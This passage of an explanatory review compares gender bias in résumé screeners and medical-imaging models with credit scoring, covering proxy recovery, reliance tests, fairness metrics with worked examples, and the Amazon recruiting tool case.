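# Gender bias in hiring and healthcare models, and what it suggests for credit scoring

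## How a scoring model works and what counts as gender bias in it

A scoring model is a formula that turns facts about a person into a number, usually an estimate of how likely some event is. Lenders use these models to judge whether an applicant will repay, employers use them to rank résumés, and hospitals use them to flag disease on scans. To build a modern model, a developer supplies records of many past cases, and a computer derives the formula from the patterns that best predict how each case ended. Gender is a protected attribute, which means the law forbids lenders and employers to base decisions on it, so developers usually leave it out of the records. The result is a gender-blind model, and the literature calls this approach "fairness through unawareness". The main dispute is whether it keeps gender out of the decisions.

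In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) trace concern about bias in credit algorithms largely to earlier findings about healthcare, criminal risk assessment and hiring. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an advocacy group, makes a similar connection in *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*. It describes how Amazon's recruiting tool penalised women's résumés and a healthcare algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients, then argues that lending algorithms could reproduce past discrimination in a similar way. The news site IOL reported that a New York regulator opened an inquiry into a UnitedHealth care algorithm weeks before it took up a complaint that the Apple Card's algorithm was sexist, which City & State described in *DFS superintendent tackles algorithm bias with Apple Card probe* (2019). The regulator later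 concluded that the evidence showed no unlawful discrimination by the Apple Card, PaymentsJournal reported.

People who study gender bias in credit scoring borrow examples from hiring and medicine partly because lenders guard their data. Coots and colleagues note that researchers and regulators have rarely seen everything a lender's model uses. The borrowed examples are good evidence about lending only where the same mechanism operates there too, and checking that requires examining how the models work.

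### Inputs, label, score and cut-off

Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, give a compact description that fits the other fields too. The inputs, written X, are what the lender knows about an applicant: income, debts, occupation, payment history, the size of the loan. The label, Y, is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, here 1 for a borrower who repays and 0 for one who defaults. The model's score is its estimate of the chance of repayment given the inputs:

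p(X) = Pr(Y = 1 | X)

The lender then picks a cut-off based on how much risk it will accept, and approves everyone who scores above it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) uses American credit scores, which run from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, and about 82% of people with that score did not default.

A diagnostic model does the same thing with an image. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes how a neural network passes the scan through a series of layers that convert it into a list of numerical features. A last layer then weights those features and adds them up into a probability of disease. Amazon's widely cited résumé screener learned from ten years of the company's own hiring and rated applicants for technical jobs from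 one to five, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

| | Résumé screener | Diagnostic model | Credit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The text of a résumé | A scan, such as a chest X-ray | Income, debts, payment history, loan terms |
| What the model predicts (the label) | Whether the employer would hire or favour the applicant | Whether a disease or abnormality is present | Whether the borrower will repay |
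| Who decides | A recruiter, or the employer's software | A doctor, with the score as one piece of evidence | A loan officer, or the lender's software |
| Whose outcomes are later seen | People the employer hired | Patients whose scans a doctor also read | Borrowers whose loans the lender approved |

The label row matters most for the comparison with lending. "Was hired" records a manager's decision, so a model trained to predict it also learns any prejudice in that decision. A model trained to predict "defaulted" learns from what borrowers did, so it cannot copy a loan officer's prejudice as directly, although the officer's choices still determine which borrowers are in the data. The Leadership Conference's argument concerns algorithms that learn from past loan *decisions*, which some lenders may have built. It cites a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 between Massachusetts and the student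 lender Earnest, which the state had accused of training models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". So before applying a lesson from hiring to a credit model, one has to check which label that model used.

Medical labels fall somewhere in between. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the labels came from software that read radiologists' written reports. Whether a patient has a disease is a fact, but the label can be wrong if the radiologist misread the image or the software misread the report.

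The last row of the table describes a problem known as selective labels. A lender finds out who repays only among the people it lent to, and Hurlin and colleagues point out that these borrowers are not a random selection from the population. The applicants it refused might have repaid, but the lender can never learn this from its own records. An employer has the same problem with the people it turned away. The problem is smaller in medicine, at least in research archives, because a radiologist's report exists even for the scans that a model would have marked as clear.

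### Recovery, reliance, outcomes and errors

People who call a model biased against women may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

**Recovery** means predicting a person's gender from inputs that do not state it. An input that carries information about gender is a proxy. To show recovery, a researcher trains a second model to predict gender from the first model's inputs and tests it on people who were not in its training data. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If the second model scores how likely each person is to be a woman, an AUC of 0.5 means that it ranks a random woman above a random man half the time, which is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1.0 means that it always ranks the woman higher.

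**Reliance** means that the model's score changes because of the gender information in its inputs. This is a stronger claim than recovery, and recovery does not establish it. Glocker and colleagues explain why with a toy problem in which a computer sorts symbols by colour and by shape. Both tasks may need the same features with different weights, so the features used to sort colours could also reveal shapes, even though shape has no bearing on the colour answer. Similarly, a patient's sex may be recoverable from a network's internal features even if the last layer, which produces the diagnosis, does not use it.

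Evidence that a model relies on gender therefore has to come from an intervention, in which the researcher removes or alters the gender signal and measures how the predictions change. Kim and colleagues did this with about 230,000 chest X-rays. They recovered sex from the features of six image models with an AUC of 0.942. They then subtracted the part of the features that a linear formula could predict from the patient's sex, retrained the classifiers that detect ten findings, and found that AUC fell by less than 0.001 on average. Heart failure was harder to recover, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifiers' AUC by 0.018, the largest loss among the 24 patient characteristics they tried. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a more flexible model could still recover sex almost perfectly after the subtraction, so a diagnostic model that combines features in more complicated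 ways might still use it.

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* checks whether fairness measures change with how strongly a model's features encode the attribute. Recovering the attribute from the features doesn't show whether that information is linked to the harm, but a correlation of this kind would at least connect the two.

**Unequal outcomes** are differences in the rate at which men and women receive the favourable decision. Measuring them requires only a list of decisions and each person's gender. Gender data can be hard to get in American consumer lending, because the law bars lenders from recording gender outside mortgages. Coots and colleagues had to use estimates based on first names. The usual measure is the selection-rate ratio, also called the disparate-impact or adverse-impact ratio, which is women's rate of favourable decisions divided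 by men's. A long-standing American guideline for hiring, which Hurlin and colleagues quote, treats a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact.

Men and women can have nearly equal outcomes even when their gender can be partly predicted from the rest of the data. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) predicted gender from Taiwanese credit-card data with an AUC of up to 0.65, while selection-rate ratios between men and women stayed close to 1.0. Approval rates can also differ because of real differences in income or debts, without the model using gender at all.

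One can instead compare men and women with similar finances, but the result depends on which differences one adjusts for. If the comparison leaves out something the lender considered, it may over- or understate discrimination. If it adjusts for every input of a gender-blind model, the effect of gender comes out at zero, as Coots and colleagues observe, because two people with identical inputs always receive identical scores. Such an audit will therefore find no bias in any gender-blind model, even one that badly misjudges women as a group.

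**Unequal errors among equally qualified people** are the hardest finding to establish and usually the most serious. The comparison covers only people who should have received a positive result, such as applicants who would have repaid, candidates who could have done the job, or patients who were ill. The false-negative rate is the share of these people whom the model missed. Calculating it requires knowing how refused applicants would have turned out, but selective labels leave those outcomes unrecorded. Records that cover many lenders help, since a person refused by one may repay another. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* used about 300,000 scores from a credit bureau and found that, under a single cut-off, Black people who did not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who did not default. The same method would work equally well for gender.

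### A worked example

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for the same loan, and 80 of the men and 88 of the women would repay it. The lender approves 70 of each.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 88 |
| Approved | 70 | 70 |
| Approved and repay | 66 | 66 |
| Would repay, but refused | 14 | 22 |
| False-negative rate | 14 ÷ 80 = 17.5% | 22 ÷ 88 = 25% |

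The lender refuses a quarter of the creditworthy women but just over a sixth of the creditworthy men. The selection-rate ratio does not reflect this difference, because the lender approves 70% of each group, which gives a ratio of 1.0. Equal approval rates are therefore the wrong target when one group is more likely to repay.

The lender would also have trouble noticing the disparity. Its books show 70 approvals and 66 repayments for men, and the same for women. The 14 men and 22 women it wrongly turned away are recorded only as refusals, along with the people who would have defaulted. Studies label this error differently. These figures count repayment as the positive case, as Hurlin and colleagues do, so a creditworthy person refused a loan is a false negative, but in a study that predicts default the same person is a false positive.

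A score is calibrated if people who receive the same score have the same actual rate of the outcome, whatever their group. If a model gives a group of men and a group of women a 90% chance of repaying, about 90% of each group should repay. A lender can check this among its existing borrowers, so calibration is more practical to measure than the false-negative rate, but the check leaves out applicants the lender rejected. Coots and colleagues rebuilt a lender's gender-blind model and found that it was well calibrated for men but slightly overestimated women's risk of default.

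A model can harm women because it ignores gender. Hurlin and colleagues give the example of car insurance, where women have fewer severe accidents than men with the same driving history, so a rule that charges both the same for the same history overcharges women. Whether a model relies on gender is therefore a separate question from whether it harms women.

The AUC is a poor guide to gender bias because it measures how well a model ranks people, and a model can rank people well while scoring a whole group too low. When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to their model, the miscalibration went away, but the AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667.

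*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score can satisfy all these measures at once only when prediction is perfect or both groups have the same base rate, the overall share of repayers. A calibrated score has to average out to each group's base rate, so in the example the women's average must exceed the men's by eight points. But if repayers of both genders received one average score and defaulters another, the gap would reach eight points only with perfect prediction.

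For yes-or-no decisions, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the conflict into one equation. Let p be the base rate, PPV the share of approved applicants who repay, FNR the false-negative rate, and FPR the false-positive rate, which here is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the example, PPV is 66 ÷ 70, about 94%, for both groups. With a base rate of 80% and a false-negative rate of 17.5%, the equation gives a false-positive rate of 20% for men, or 4 of the 20 who would default. For women it gives 33%, or 4 of 12. To refuse creditworthy women no more often than creditworthy men, while keeping the same repayment rate among the people it approves, the lender would have to approve 77 women instead of 70. The selection-rate ratio would rise to 1.1, and the share of would-be defaulters approved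 would rise to 37% for women, against 20% for men. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) states the general rule that, when base rates are unequal, one can equalise both the treatment of qualified people and the reliability of approvals only by letting the false-positive rates differ.

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and it does not require proof of conscious intent, according to the federal consumer-finance regulator's examination manual (CFPB, 2019). Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms one group more without sufficient justification. For a lender, sufficient justification meant a "legitimate business need" that less harmful means could not reasonably meet (CFPB, 2015). Showing that someone could infer an applicant's gender from the file is not enough to establish either kind.

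## How models recover gender from data that does not state it

Deleting the gender column from a dataset may remove very little information about gender. If men and women differ slightly on many of the remaining columns, a model can add up the differences and identify most people's gender, even though no single column reveals much. Researchers have shown this with résumés, biographies and medical scans.

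### How weak proxies add up

If an input's values follow equally wide bell-shaped (normal) curves among men and women, but women's average is d = 0.2 standard deviations higher, the curves overlap almost completely. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. In this case, a random woman has a higher value than a random man about 56% of the time, so this input alone recovers gender with an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing.

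Suppose there are k inputs like this, and that among people of the same gender they are independent, so one input carries no information about the others. When a model adds them up, the gap between women's and men's average totals is k × d. The standard deviation of the total grows more slowly, to √k, because a high value on one input often offsets a low value on another. Measured in standard deviations, the gap between the groups is therefore kd/√k, or d√k.

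The AUC is the chance that a random woman's total exceeds a random man's. In the same units, the difference between their totals averages d√k, and its standard deviation is √2 rather than 1 because both totals vary. This gives

AUC = Φ(d√k/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. With d = 0.2, 25 inputs give an AUC of 0.76 and 100 give 0.92. At 0.92, a model that drew its line halfway between the two averages would classify 84% of people correctly.

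When some inputs reveal more about gender than others, d√k becomes the square root of the sum of the squared d's, so one input with d = 1 carries as much information about gender as 25 inputs with d = 0.2. A first name is usually an even stronger proxy than an input with d = 1, but deleting it leaves all the weak proxies in place.

Real inputs are rarely independent. Job title, salary and industry overlap, for instance, so each adds less about gender once a model has the other two. If every pair of inputs has the same correlation ρ among people of one gender, the random variation no longer cancels as well, and the formula becomes

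AUC = Φ(d√k / √(2[1 + (k − 1)ρ]))

| Number of inputs, each with d = 0.2 | AUC if independent | AUC if ρ = 0.1 | AUC if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between inputs caps the AUC, and going from 25 inputs to 100 hardly raises it. Kim and colleagues found a similar overlap when they removed patient characteristics from the features of chest X-ray models. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered diagnostic AUC by about 44% less than the sum of the losses from removing each separately, partly because the two heart conditions often occur in the same patients.

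Correlation between inputs can occasionally make gender easier to infer. If women score higher on one of two positively correlated inputs and lower on the other, comparing the two cancels out the variation they share, so the gender difference is clearer. Two such inputs, each with d = 0.2, give an AUC of 0.58 if they are independent and 0.61 if their correlation is 0.5.

The formula is only a rough guide, because real inputs seldom follow neat bell curves. It also assumes that the model already has the right weights, which in practice it must learn from examples. But it puts very different results on one scale. Seven or eight independent inputs with d = 0.2 would give an AUC of 0.65, the highest that Navya and colleagues got from Taiwanese credit-card data. An AUC of 0.82 would take about 42 such inputs, and 0.97 about 177.

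### Résumés and biographies

Many of the hundreds of words in a résumé are weak proxies for gender. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) measured how much these words reveal together, using 709,000 résumés from eight American IT firms and each applicant's self-reported gender. Men and women often apply for different jobs, so a model could guess gender from occupation alone. To limit this, they paired men's and women's résumés that listed the same level of degree, the same field of study, similar skills and a similar amount of experience, which left 348,000. They then deleted gendered material in stages and tested how well a model could still identify gender on résumés held back from training.

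| Deleted from the résumés | Model | AUC, all applicants | AUC, applicants for the same job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before pairing) | Word counts | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Nothing (after pairing) | Word counts | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word counts | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 | 0.72 |
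| The same material | BigBird | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing words | BigBird | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing words | BigBird | 0.54 | 0.52 |

A model that only counted words still predicted gender with an AUC of 0.75 after names, gendered words and hobbies were removed. BigBird, a neural network that also uses word order and context, reached 0.82 on the same text. The AUC was almost as high among people who had applied for the same job, so differences in the jobs men and women apply for explain little of the result.

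Some clues remained because the list of gendered words had only 29 entries. It missed "his", "brother" and "actress", which were all among BigBird's strongest clues. Other clues reflected people's backgrounds: "eagle" and "scout" pointed to men, while "ballet" and "Wellesley", a women's college, pointed to women. Style differed too, with "aggressively" more typical of men and "collaboratively" of women. The missed words probably explain little of the result, because deleting the 100 most revealing words lowered the AUC only from 0.82 to 0.81. The signal was spread thinly over a huge vocabulary, as one would expect if it came from many weak proxies.

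Parasurama and Sedoc had to delete 40,000 words to bring the AUC close to 0.5, and even that result may overstate how well deletion works. They did not retrain BigBird after each deletion, and a model trained on the shortened résumés might have found other clues to gender.

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) examined whether a model still makes different errors for men and women after the obvious gender words are removed. They collected 397,340 English-language biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations from professor to rapper. The opening sentence of each biography stated the person's occupation, so they trained models to predict it from the rest of the text. One version of each model used all of that remaining text, and the other used the same text without first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms".

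To measure how much gender information remained in the scrubbed biographies, the researchers drew a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, so that occupation alone could not reveal gender. A word-based model identified gender with 65.5% accuracy, and a neural network with 68.2%. If the scores were normally distributed, these accuracies would correspond to an AUC of roughly 0.71 to 0.75. That is close to the AUC obtained from word counts on résumés, though half of the biographies were no longer than about 72 words.

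De-Arteaga and colleagues compared errors for men and women using the true-positive rate, the share of people in an occupation whom the model correctly places there. With the full text, the word-based model correctly classified 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the model classified correctly. A recruiter who used the model to find surgeons would therefore see a smaller share of women than the profession has.

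Across occupations, the fewer women in a field, the worse the models did at recognising them compared with men. The correlation between women's share of an occupation and the gap in true-positive rates was between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the model. Scrubbing the text narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but the correlation was still between 0.71 and 0.74, and some occupations still had large gaps.

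Proxies may explain part of the gap that remained after scrubbing. The words that most revealed gender in the scrubbed text included "women", "husband" and "mother", and the neural network gave "women" more weight in predicting occupation when it had no pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that men and women may specialise in different parts of the same occupation. If so, some of the gap would come from the work people describe, and better scrubbing would not remove it.

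### Medical images

A neural network can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, though ophthalmologists cannot. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*. They trained networks on about 1.8 million retinal photographs from 284,335 patients to predict several risk factors for heart disease, including sex. They then tested the networks on 12,026 participants in a British health study and 999 patients of an American eye-screening service. The AUC for sex was 0.97 in both groups. The AUC for smoking, which they could test only in the British group, was 0.71.

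Poplin and colleagues trained smaller networks to highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. For sex, these networks mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The location alone doesn't explain the prediction, and *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind it as elusive. That paper also reports the result of Poplin and colleagues as an accuracy of up to 97%, but the figure is an AUC of 0.97. If the scores were normally distributed, a model with that AUC would classify about 91% of patients correctly.

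Later studies have had similar results with other data. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.93 for sex from a single photograph and 0.95 from both eyes combined. The two photographs are overlapping proxies. If they were independent, combining them would have raised the AUC to about 0.98, and the smaller improvement implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 between the two eyes' scores among patients of the same sex. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) reports that a model successfully predicted sex in patients with diabetic eye disease, using far fewer training images than Poplin and colleagues had.

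*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks also predicted sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from a different institution. This is less surprising than the retinal result, because men's and women's hearts are known to differ in structure. The same networks predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not generalize well to the other institution. The networks seem to have predicted race mainly by detecting other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups.

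The best-known study of this kind is about race, not sex. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. A review from the same year, *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection*, adds that the networks could still do this on outside datasets and on images too degraded for experts to recognise as medical scans. Differences in age or tissue density did not explain this ability.

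*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a chest X-ray model with three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, who judged the sex, age and race of patients from 480 X-rays. The model's internal features revealed more about these characteristics than the radiologists could see. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, showed that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. That study concerns race, but its inputs are a short list of numbers, which resembles a credit file more than an X-ray does.

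### Why recovery does not show reliance

Researchers can test whether a text model relies on gender words by changing only those words. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the biographies in their dataset and swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she". The predicted occupation changed for 4.6% of biographies with the neural network, 5.5% with the word-based model and 12.2% with a third model that represented each biography as an average of its words' meanings. The word-based model had classed some female surgeons as professors or physicians, but it classed them correctly once their biographies used male pronouns. These models therefore relied on explicit gender words. The test leaves subtler proxies in place, so it cannot measure how much a model trained without explicit gender words relies on them.

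An X-ray has no pronouns to swap, so researchers often probe the network's internal features instead. They take a network trained to detect disease, replace its last layer, and train only the new layer to predict the patient's sex. The other layers stay fixed, so each scan always produces the same features. If the new layer can predict sex for patients it wasn't trained on, the features contain information about sex.

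Gichoya and colleagues applied this test to race. An early version of their paper concluded that disease models were likely to learn cues about race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making" (quoted in Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*). Glocker and colleagues thought the test could not support this conclusion, and they ran it on networks that could not have learned to use sex in a diagnosis.

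Glocker and colleagues used two collections of chest X-rays, one from Stanford with 127,118 scans and one from Boston with 183,207. They probed four networks: a disease detector trained on all patients, another trained only on men, a network trained on everyday photographs, and an untrained network with random settings. The probe recovered sex with an AUC above 0.90 from every network except the untrained one, where it still did well. A network trained without medical images cannot have learned to diagnose women differently, and one trained only on men had no female patients from which to learn a difference. The probe was picking up information already in the X-rays that the network had not discarded.

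A network's last layer can ignore information that its inputs contain. Suppose the last layer adds two features to get a disease score. Women average one point more than men on the first feature and one point less on the second. A probe can recover sex by subtracting the second feature from the first, since the result is two points higher for women on average. But the two differences cancel out in the sum, so women and men have the same average disease score.

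To see whether real disease detectors behave like this, Glocker and colleagues trained a single network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its diagnoses were about as accurate as before, although the extra training should have improved them if sex were useful for detecting disease. Sex became the largest source of variation among the network's features, while disease varied along a separate direction. The original disease detector showed no obvious grouping by sex. Glocker and colleagues warn that a visual check like this could miss weak links, and they found small differences between men's and women's disease scores in some statistical tests on the combined network.

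Parasurama and Sedoc found a similar hint about hiring when they also trained BigBird to predict which applicants would get a callback. They deleted gender clues until the AUC for gender fell to about 0.7, and the callback predictions were no less accurate, so the deleted words can't have mattered much to them. They nevertheless conclude that even a simple screening model will distinguish men from women and pass on any bias in its training data. That may be right, but their experiments do not show it, because they did not compare the scores of equally qualified men and women.

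Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence on what makes a model rely on a characteristic. Removing sex from the features of chest X-ray models barely affected their diagnoses. Across all 24 characteristics, the strength of a characteristic's association with the disease in the patients' records explained about half of the variation in how much accuracy fell when it was removed. Adding how easily a probe could recover the characteristic explained less than one percentage point more. Sex was very easy to recover but only weakly associated with the ten findings, so the models relied on it little. Age was more strongly associated with them, and removing it reduced accuracy more.

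Kim and colleagues also repeated the test on five characteristics with a method that can remove more than a linear formula captures. Sex and race again had the least effect, though not quite zero. If credit models work the same way, the strength of the association between gender and default in the lender's data matters most, and much more than how easily gender can be recovered. But all these results come from general-purpose networks whose features stayed fixed, and a network trained from the start for one task might learn to use sex more.

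### Recovery and unequal errors at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, where they trained networks in full for particular diseases. They built 3,456 models from chest X-rays taken in Boston, varying the diagnosis, the training method and the settings. As in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, the idea was to check whether the models whose features revealed more about patients also had more unequal errors.

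In several cases, models that encoded more demographic information also had larger gaps in error rates between groups. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, the correlation between how well a probe recovered sex and how far false-negative rates differed between men and women was 0.59. The corresponding correlation for age was 0.82 in models that predicted whether a scan was free of disease. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts, which are patterns that correlate with a disease in the data but have no clinical basis.

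The correlations alone do not prove this, since some settings might preserve more demographic information and, for a separate reason, make errors more unequal. Changing how the models were trained gives better evidence. In ordinary models for detecting enlarged hearts, false-negative rates for the youngest and oldest adults differed by about 20 percentage points. Training methods designed to prevent shortcuts could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. But these methods change the whole network, so it is hard to be sure that removing age information closed the gap.

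The gaps between the sexes were often much smaller than those between age groups. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also tested models that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, which reveal sex very clearly. Even so, false-negative rates differed by only 3 percentage points between men and women, compared with 43 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80. For skin images, the gaps were under 2 points.

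Kim and colleagues found no such benefit from removing information. When they removed information about heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together, diagnostic AUC fell by 0.026, but the gaps between the sexes and between age groups stayed the same on average. Differences in method may explain why the two studies disagree. Kim and colleagues subtracted information from finished features and compared AUCs, whereas Yang and colleagues retrained whole networks and compared error rates at a cut-off. Subtraction may leave a shortcut partly in place, and AUC can miss differences that appear when a model must give a yes-or-no answer.

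Among models that predicted whether a scan was free of disease, those with more equal error rates for men and women tended to have less equal calibration, with a correlation of −0.73 between the two gaps. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable in general.

Yang and colleagues tested their models on X-rays from other hospitals. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere. But in 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere, and in 3 more the relationship was weak. They also tested a model trained at Stanford that wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at almost the same rate. On the Boston scans, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A lender that takes a model from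 one market to another could have the same problem, though nobody can infer the size of the effect from X-rays.

A hospital choosing a model usually has no data from the other places where it will be used. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing. Picking a model whose features revealed little about patients' demographics led to smaller gaps between demographic groups elsewhere than picking the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital, on average across 42 comparisons. They do not recommend removing demographic information in every case. Sex is a cause of some diseases, such as breast cancer, and a model for those diseases should rely on it as much as its actual effect justifies.

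## Hiring systems that learn from past choices

Kim and colleagues found that chest X-ray models relied most on the patient characteristics most strongly associated with disease in the records. An employer's records can also link gender to hiring decisions, even when gender has nothing to do with ability. Employers can't measure how well most applicants would do a job, so developers often train a résumé screener to predict past decisions about interviews or offers. If the people who made those decisions preferred men, being a man helps predict the decision.

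Hospitals have a related problem when they use the cost of a patient's care as the label for how ill the patient is. Credit models trained on repayment have less of this problem.

### How a model copies a preference

Suppose that four in five qualified applicants for a job are men, and managers have hired 50% of the qualified men and 30% of the qualified women. A developer trains a model to predict which applicants the managers hired. For simplicity, suppose also that these applicants' résumés differ only in their clues to gender.

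If w is the chance that an applicant is a woman, given everything on the résumé, the most accurate score is

score = 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.3 × w = 0.5 − 0.2w

| What the résumé reveals | w | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant is a man | 0 | 0.50 |
| Nothing about gender | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| A man or a woman, with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Very probably a woman | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| The applicant is a woman | 1 | 0.30 |

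A model with a perfect proxy for gender scores qualified men at 0.5 and equally qualified women at 0.3. Without any proxy, it scores both groups at 0.46, the share of all qualified applicants the managers hired.

The 0.2 in the formula is the gap between the managers' hiring rates for men and women. If the managers had hired half of each group, everyone would score 0.5, no matter how clearly the résumés revealed gender. Proxies do harm in this example only because the label is biased.

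Deleting an obvious proxy for gender helps the people it identifies. Suppose one woman in ten has the word "women's" on her résumé, no man does, and nothing else on the résumés indicates gender. Those women score 0.30, while all the men and the other women score just over 0.46. Deleting the word gives everyone 0.46. But if the résumés also contain many weak proxies, the model can still use them to estimate whether an applicant is a woman, and the gap partly returns.

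Standard accuracy checks would not catch the problem. The model with the perfect proxy is calibrated to its label, because managers hired 30% of the people it scores at 0.3. It is also slightly more accurate than the model without proxies, with an average squared error of 0.242 instead of 0.248. A developer who compared the two on accuracy would pick the model that marks women down. To detect the bias, the developer would need information beyond the label, such as how well people would have done the job.

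A cut-off can make the model more biased than the managers were. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 0.4, the model with the perfect proxy selects every qualified man and no qualified women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's falls from 0.6 under the managers to zero under the model. The managers' decisions varied, so they hired some women, but the model applies their average preference every time.

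### Amazon's résumé screener

The evidence for the best-known case of a biased résumé screener comes from a single news report. The Reuters story *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

They said that a team at Amazon's engineering hub in Edinburgh had been building programs to review résumés since 2014. The team grew to about a dozen people and wanted software that could search the web for candidates worth recruiting. It created 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés.

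By 2015 Amazon had realised that the models' ratings for software developers and other technical staff were not gender-neutral. The models had learned from résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. The models marked down résumés with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources didn't name. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants share, such as writing common types of code. One source said they instead favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

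Amazon edited the models to treat "women's" and the other known terms neutrally. The sources acknowledged that the models could still sort people in other discriminatory ways. Parasurama and Sedoc's later experiments support that concern, since deleting the 100 most revealing words from résumés hardly affected how well a model could predict gender.

The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and the sources said that Amazon shut the project down when the results were almost random. Executives had lost hope in it, and the company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. One source said that Amazon kept a much simpler version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles. Another said that a new team was trying again, this time with a focus on diversity.

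The tool's effect on real applicants is unclear. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters had never evaluated candidates with the tool, but it gave no further details and did not deny that they had seen the recommendations.

Amazon declined to discuss the tool's problems, so outsiders cannot check most of the account. Neither the company nor Dastin published the size of the penalties, the scores that men and women received, or any error rates. If the sources are right, the models relied on explicit clues to gender, but outsiders still can't tell how many fewer women the tool recommended, or whether it missed qualified women more often than qualified men. A tool with nearly random results would have missed many qualified men and women.

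Dastin also doesn't say exactly what label the models learned to predict. A shortage of women in the data, which people often blame for the bias, does not by itself teach a model to mark women down. In the worked example, only one in five qualified applicants is a woman, but the model would not penalise women if managers had hired men and women at the same rate. Amazon's label probably favoured men as well. It may have recorded managers' choices or rewarded similarity to existing staff. Goodman gives an explanation close to the second in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, arguing that software which looks for résumés like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

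Like Amazon's tool, another résumé screener favoured applicants on suspicious grounds. In an audit mentioned in *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025), the two factors that counted most in an applicant's favour were being named Jared and having played lacrosse at high school.

### When a model is less biased than recruiters

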